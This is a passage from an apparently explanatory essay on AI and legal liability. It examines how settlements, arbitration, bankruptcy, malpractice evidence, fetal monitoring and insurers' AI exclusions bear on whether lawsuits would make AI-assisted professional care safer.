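Other members of Congress want more liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let injured people bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court.

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. State negligence law and state statutes such as California's SB 53 therefore still apply, and the voluntary White House accord doesn't change that.

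### Lawsuits that end without a rule

Even where the law allows a claim, the parties may settle before a court decides it. A company that faces many similar lawsuits has reason to settle the ones it expects to lose, because a loss could set a precedent that affects the others. The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this advantage of "repeat players" in his 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*.

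Suppose a chatbot company faces a lawsuit for $2.5 million and has an 80% chance of losing. Its expected loss from this case is $2 million. Thirty similar claims are waiting, and each would become $500,000 more expensive if the company lost and $500,000 cheaper if it won. The expected effect on those claims is

$$30 \times 500{,}000 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 9{,}000{,}000$$

The company would therefore pay up to $11 million to avoid a judgment, while the family might accept anything above $2 million. If the company had only a 20% chance of losing, it would prefer a trial, because it would expect to save $9 million on the other claims and lose only $500,000 on this one.

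These figures are invented, but they show why the cases that courts decide may give a misleading picture of the law. Companies can settle the strongest claims and fight the weakest, so the published rulings will tend to favour them. A family that wants a public verdict can refuse to settle, but it would give up a lot of money to improve the law for other people.

In *arbitration*, the parties agree to have a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court, usually in confidence, and the decision binds no one else. Many companies put such an agreement in their terms of use. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate hearing that Character Technologies had pushed her family's claim into arbitration under terms her son had accepted as a teenager. Some American healthcare providers, including Kaiser Permanente in California, also require members to arbitrate malpractice claims.

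People who never agreed to a company's arbitration terms can normally still sue in court. Examples include a pedestrian hit by a driverless car and a patient who has no account with the company behind a hospital's software. Arbitration is therefore likely to keep more claims by chatbot users out of court than claims by bystanders.

Insolvency can stop a case at any stage. Character.AI, a defendant in the *Garcia* case, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. By early December a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval, according to the company. An American bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and injured people then have to share what remains with other creditors. If the unsecured creditors, including injured people, were owed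 $320 million and received the whole $32 million, a family with a $1 million claim would collect $100,000. That might not cover the cost of proving what the company should have done differently. Insurance could pay more, and a solvent co-defendant, such as Google, which Garcia also sued, would still be worth suing.

The state cases against OpenAI are less exposed to some of these problems. A state isn't bound by the arbitration terms that ChatGPT's users accept, and it can afford a long case. States often settle too, but usually in a public document that lists what the company must do, and sometimes in an enforceable court order. Such a settlement would bind only OpenAI, but its rivals could read it, and an expert for a plaintiff suing one of them could use it to argue that the same precautions were practical for that company.

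## Whether liability makes professional practice safer

A ruling or a public settlement protects patients only if professionals hear of it, change what they do, and change it for the better. Many never hear of it. In *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada widened surgeons' duty to explain the risks of an operation. When Gerald Robertson surveyed Canadian surgeons two years later, only 26% had heard of the decision. Almost 60% of those, or about 15% of all surgeons, had changed their practice because of it. That share had grown when he looked again some years later.

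### How eye doctors and therapists responded

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a routine glaucoma test. Jerry Wiley's 1981 study compared how often ophthalmologists in 17 states routinely tested patients in that age group. Washington ranked thirteenth in 1973 and fifth in 1977, and its largest rise came in the year after the ruling. But Wiley attributed only a small part of the increase to the ruling, because testing had also risen in other states.

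He may have been too cautious. Doctors elsewhere could have heard about *Helling* and expected their own courts to follow it. The ruling would then have raised testing in the states he used for comparison too. But testing might also have spread there without the ruling, and his figures can't separate the two explanations.

Optometrists also changed their habits. In *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists*, Ruskiewicz, Godio and colleagues (1983) measured an increase in tonometry on patients under 40 at two institutions in Pennsylvania and Maryland, and cited signs of the same change in private practices nationwide. They warned that the extra testing might add to the cost of eye care and saw no strong indication that care had improved.

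Professionals can also follow a simpler rule than the one the court laid down. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the parents of a murdered student sued because her killer had told his therapist of his plans. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists had a duty to warn the intended victim. Two years later it replaced that duty with a duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim, which might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. *Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes three earlier studies that found widespread effects on therapists' work. In two of them, therapists still understood the duty as a duty to warn.

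Hospitals could likewise reduce a duty of reasonable AI oversight to the routine countersigning that Sánchez warns about.

### When states changed the standard of care

The economist and lawyer Michael Frakes found a better test of whether doctors respond to the law. American courts once judged doctors by local practice, and states switched to a national standard at different times. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Frakes compared treatment rates before and after states switched, using other states to control for national trends.

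After a state adopted a national standard, the gap between its treatment rates and the national average shrank by 30 to 50%. For example, a state with a caesarean rate 6 percentage points above the average would have ended up 3 to 4 points above it. Rates in states below the average rose. A follow-up by Frakes and his co-authors, *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), found that counties' surgery rates also moved towards the national rate, especially in rural areas.

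This is good evidence that the content of the standard of care affects what doctors do. It is much weaker evidence that the effect is beneficial, since Frakes found no associated change in patients' health in the 2013 study. A standard based on common practice encourages doctors to follow common practice, whether or not it is the best treatment.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) used hospital discharge records to study states that changed how they defined negligence. It found evidence that quality may improve when the law requires better care, but no evidence that quality fell when states relaxed the standard or capped damages. The improvement appeared in areas where care had been relatively poor, with fewer injuries to mothers and fewer preventable complications. So if a court required hospitals to test AI on their own patients, the requirement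 would probably most affect hospitals that currently do little testing.

### Electronic fetal monitoring

Froomkin and colleagues use electronic fetal monitoring as a warning about devices that become the legally safe choice before anyone has shown that they help. The monitor continuously records a baby's heartbeat during labour so that staff can intervene if the baby seems short of oxygen. The alternative is for staff to listen to the heartbeat at intervals.

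Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (2017) reviewed 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. The table compares continuous monitoring with listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with continuous monitoring, and the range shows the statistical uncertainty.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% range | Quality of evidence |
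|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 | Moderate |
| Death around birth | 0.86 | 0.59–1.23 | Low |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84–3.63 | Low |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29–2.07 | Low |
| Birth with forceps or suction | 1.15 | 1.01–1.33 | Low |

Suppose that, with listening at intervals, 3 in every 1,000 babies would have seizures and 100 in every 1,000 women would have caesareans. On these ratios, continuous monitoring would prevent 1.5 cases of seizures and add 63 caesareans. Preventing seizures would be a benefit if it led to healthier children, but the trials haven't shown that it does. Most of the trials took place before 1994, so the balance may be different in a modern hospital.

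It is harder to establish how far fear of lawsuits explains the monitor's spread. According to the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, doctors used it in 45% of American labours in 1980, 62% in 1988 and 85% in 2002. Encouraging early studies probably explain much of the initial growth. But use kept rising after the largest trial in Cochrane's review, of almost 13,000 women, reported in 1985. Obstetricians have said in surveys that worry about liability made them monitor more. Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse argue in the *BMJ* that routine monitoring and the litigation around it still contribute to high caesarean rates.

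Staffing is another plausible reason. A nurse or midwife must return to the bedside repeatedly to listen at intervals, while one person can watch several monitors. The machine also produces a written record, which a hospital may want for clinical reasons as well as for its defence in court.

If fear of lawsuits were the main cause of the extra caesareans, weakening liability should reduce them. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews studies of state laws that make malpractice suits harder to win or less rewarding. For caesareans and other intensive obstetric procedures, 10 findings showed a decrease, 10 showed an increase and 30 showed no detectable effect. Caesareans even became more common when military doctors treated patients who could not sue.

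This makes it doubtful that liability alone explains the caesarean rate. But it doesn't rule out that liability helped entrench the monitor, because a cap on damages gives an obstetrician little reason to abandon a device that colleagues and expert witnesses treat as normal. Most likely, enthusiasm and convenience established the monitor and fear of lawsuits made it harder to give up, but no study seems to have measured how much each contributed.

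### Whether more liability means better care

The most careful review of malpractice pressure and quality is *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020). It covers 37 studies published since 1990 that compared a measure of legal risk, such as insurance premiums or limits on damages, with the quality of care.

| What the studies measured | Studies | No association | Some or limited evidence |
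|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths in other care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better medical care. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) looked at reviews from several fields, including medicine and car accidents. It found no conclusive evidence either that liability deters harm or that it doesn't, except in the case of company directors' liability to shareholders.

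These results weaken the case that lawsuits would make AI safer, but they don't show that abolishing liability would be harmless. Most of the medical studies compare slightly more legal pressure with slightly less. Lowering the maximum award for pain and suffering leaves the duty of care intact, and a doctor who is sued still loses time, sleep and reputation. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial accompanying the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) add that 21 of the 37 studies measured legal risk by claims or insurance costs. Because careless doctors attract more claims, these measures could hide a real deterrent effect.

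A few studies suggest that weaker liability harms patients. In one study that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed, deaths from medical complications rose after states capped damages for pain and suffering, and in another, non-fatal safety incidents rose. But most of the evidence they collected showed no worsening. Outside obstetrics and diagnostic tests, doctors in states with caps tended to provide fewer services, and patients generally did no worse, which suggests that some of the earlier treatment was given to guard against lawsuits. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from caps, funded the review, though the review's conclusion about quality is close to that of Mello and colleagues.

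The military studies come closest to measuring what happens without liability. Active-duty personnel treated at military hospitals can't sue for negligent care, but their family members can. Frakes and Jonathan Gruber estimated in 2019 that this immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They called the evidence suggestive. If the figure is right, defensive practice adds a fairly small amount to hospital spending.

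Doctors' own reports suggest much more defensive medicine. *Defensive Medicine* (2019) puts the share of physicians practising defensively at 68% in the five states with the highest malpractice risk and 64% in the five with the lowest. *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms* (Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues, 2010) likewise found little relationship between physicians' fears and objective measures of legal risk in a national survey. Sage and Underhill think rumours, anecdotes and political messages shape these fears more than evidence does.

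If doctors fear lawsuits about as much in states where the risk of being sued is low as in states where it is high, a statute limiting liability for AI errors may not make them more willing to overrule the software. Handing oversight to a regulator might not help either. CLEAR's *International study*, a 2026 report of research on maternity care, lists fear of complaints and regulators alongside fear of lawsuits as reasons for unnecessary interventions and for avoiding high-risk patients.

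### What insurers can enforce

Insurers can influence professionals who never read court judgments. In Massachusetts, an insurance discount for using anaesthesia monitors did so within six months. Harvard's teaching hospitals had already adopted monitoring standards in 1985, largely because anaesthesia injuries led to so many claims. Accidents fell sharply, and insurers later cut anaesthesiologists' premiums.

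Anaesthesia is probably the best example of liability improving care, but the conditions were unusually favourable. An anaesthesia accident is sudden and obvious, the injury is expensive, and an insurer can easily check whether an operating room has a monitor. An insurer could just as easily check whether a hospital records the versions of its AI software or audits a sample of scans each month, but it would struggle to check whether a radiologist thinks before agreeing with the software.

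Insurance can also make people less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Malpractice premiums usually depend more on a doctor's specialty and location than on the doctor's own record, so a doctor saves little by being more careful. Insurers don't always supervise their customers. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy liability insurance for company directors, and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies.

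### Exclusions for AI

Since 2025, some American insurers have moved to stop covering AI. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It removes cover for claims arising from almost any use, development or deployment of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, issued optional generative AI exclusions for use in general business policies from January 2026. The broadest version excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as wrongs such as defamation. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its own.

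These AI exclusions apply unevenly. General business policies often already exclude professional services, so Verisk's wording matters little to a doctor with separate malpractice cover. Verisk's wording is also limited to generative AI, so it would apply to an AI scribe that writes clinical notes but not to software that only marks tumours on a scan, while Berkley's would apply to both.

An insurance exclusion works poorly as a safety rule because it doesn't specify what a firm should do. A firm that checks every AI output loses its cover just like a firm that checks none. Without cover, a firm might still become more careful because it has to pay for its own mistakes, but that depends on whether it has the money.

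Suppose an uninsured consultancy has a 0.5% chance each year of an AI error that leads to a $2 million judgment. Checking the output would cost $3,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%, which saves $6,000 in expected harm. A large firm would pay for the checks. A firm with only $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so checking saves it just $600:

$$(0.005 - 0.002) \times 200{,}000 = 600$$

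The firm would do better financially to skip the checks and risk bankruptcy, and an injured client would recover at most a tenth of the judgment. Everyone would be better off if an insurer offered a $4,000 discount on cover to firms that do the checks.

In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, ties its cover to an audit against its own published standard. These arrangements could create de facto rules, because customers have to meet stated requirements to get a policy. Insurers will need years of claims to learn whether those requirements prevent injuries.

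Exclusions might help indirectly by pushing firms to buy this specialised cover. They could also lead firms to stop using AI for some work, which would remove dangerous tools but also useful ones, such as those that find tumours people miss.

### AI errors that lawsuits would correct

Liability should work best when an AI error quickly causes a serious injury, leaves a record, and could have been prevented by a cheap, specific step. For example, suppose a prescribing tool recommends ten times the normal dose of a drug and the patient collapses. The hospital's records show the dose, and an upper limit in the software would have blocked the recommendation.

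A missed tumour may not be discovered for years, which makes it a weaker case, but it is still a promising one because the scan stays on file and another radiologist can examine it.

Liability could make professionals too cautious about some errors. Mock jurors harshly judged radiologists who dismissed a correct AI warning, so lawsuits would probably reduce missed tumours but increase needless tests, much as fetal monitoring reduced seizures but increased caesareans.

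### Errors that victims can't see or prove

Most injuries caused by negligence never lead to a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined about 31,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, and found that negligence had injured roughly one patient in 100. Fewer than 2% of those patients filed a malpractice claim. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* (2010) points out that negligence is so hard to detect that some patients sue just to find out whether it occurred.

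The Hand formula counts all the harm that a precaution prevents, but a hospital interested only in money would count only the harm it has to pay for. If *s* is the share of losses that injured patients actually recover, the precaution saves the hospital money only when

$$B < s \times P \times L$$

Suppose a yearly audit of scan-reading software costs $20,000 and prevents $100,000 of harm. Skipping it is negligent. But if patients recover only 10% of their losses, the $20,000 audit saves the hospital only $10,000 in damages. Liability alone wouldn't make the hospital do the audit, though many hospitals would do it anyway because their staff care about patients.

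AI could reduce that share further. As Selbst points out, nobody may ever discover that software chose the wrong drug, and an AI scribe's mistakes are also hard to detect. If a tool works badly for one ethnic group, people may notice only when they compare thousands of results.

Even a patient who discovers the error may be unable to prove that it caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence had delayed the diagnosis of a man's cancer and cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. If software caused the same delay for 1,000 such patients, about 170 who would have been cured would not be, and on that reasoning none could recover damages for the lost cure. Many American states would allow compensation for the lost chance, so liability should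 deter this kind of error better there.

Making the hospital liable instead of the doctor would help with some of this, because a hospital can compare results across thousands of patients and change the software's settings, which a single doctor usually can't. Mello and colleagues and Sage and Underhill favour this change for malpractice generally. However, the hospital would still pay only for injuries that patients discover and prove.

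More patients would bring claims if hospitals told them about errors. NHS trusts in England already have a statutory duty to tell patients about serious safety incidents, but that helps only if the trust knows something went wrong. A hospital that audits its AI might have to write to hundreds of people whose scans the AI had misread, and some would sue. The hospital could avoid this by not auditing, so a disclosure rule needs somebody other than the hospital to decide when an audit takes place.
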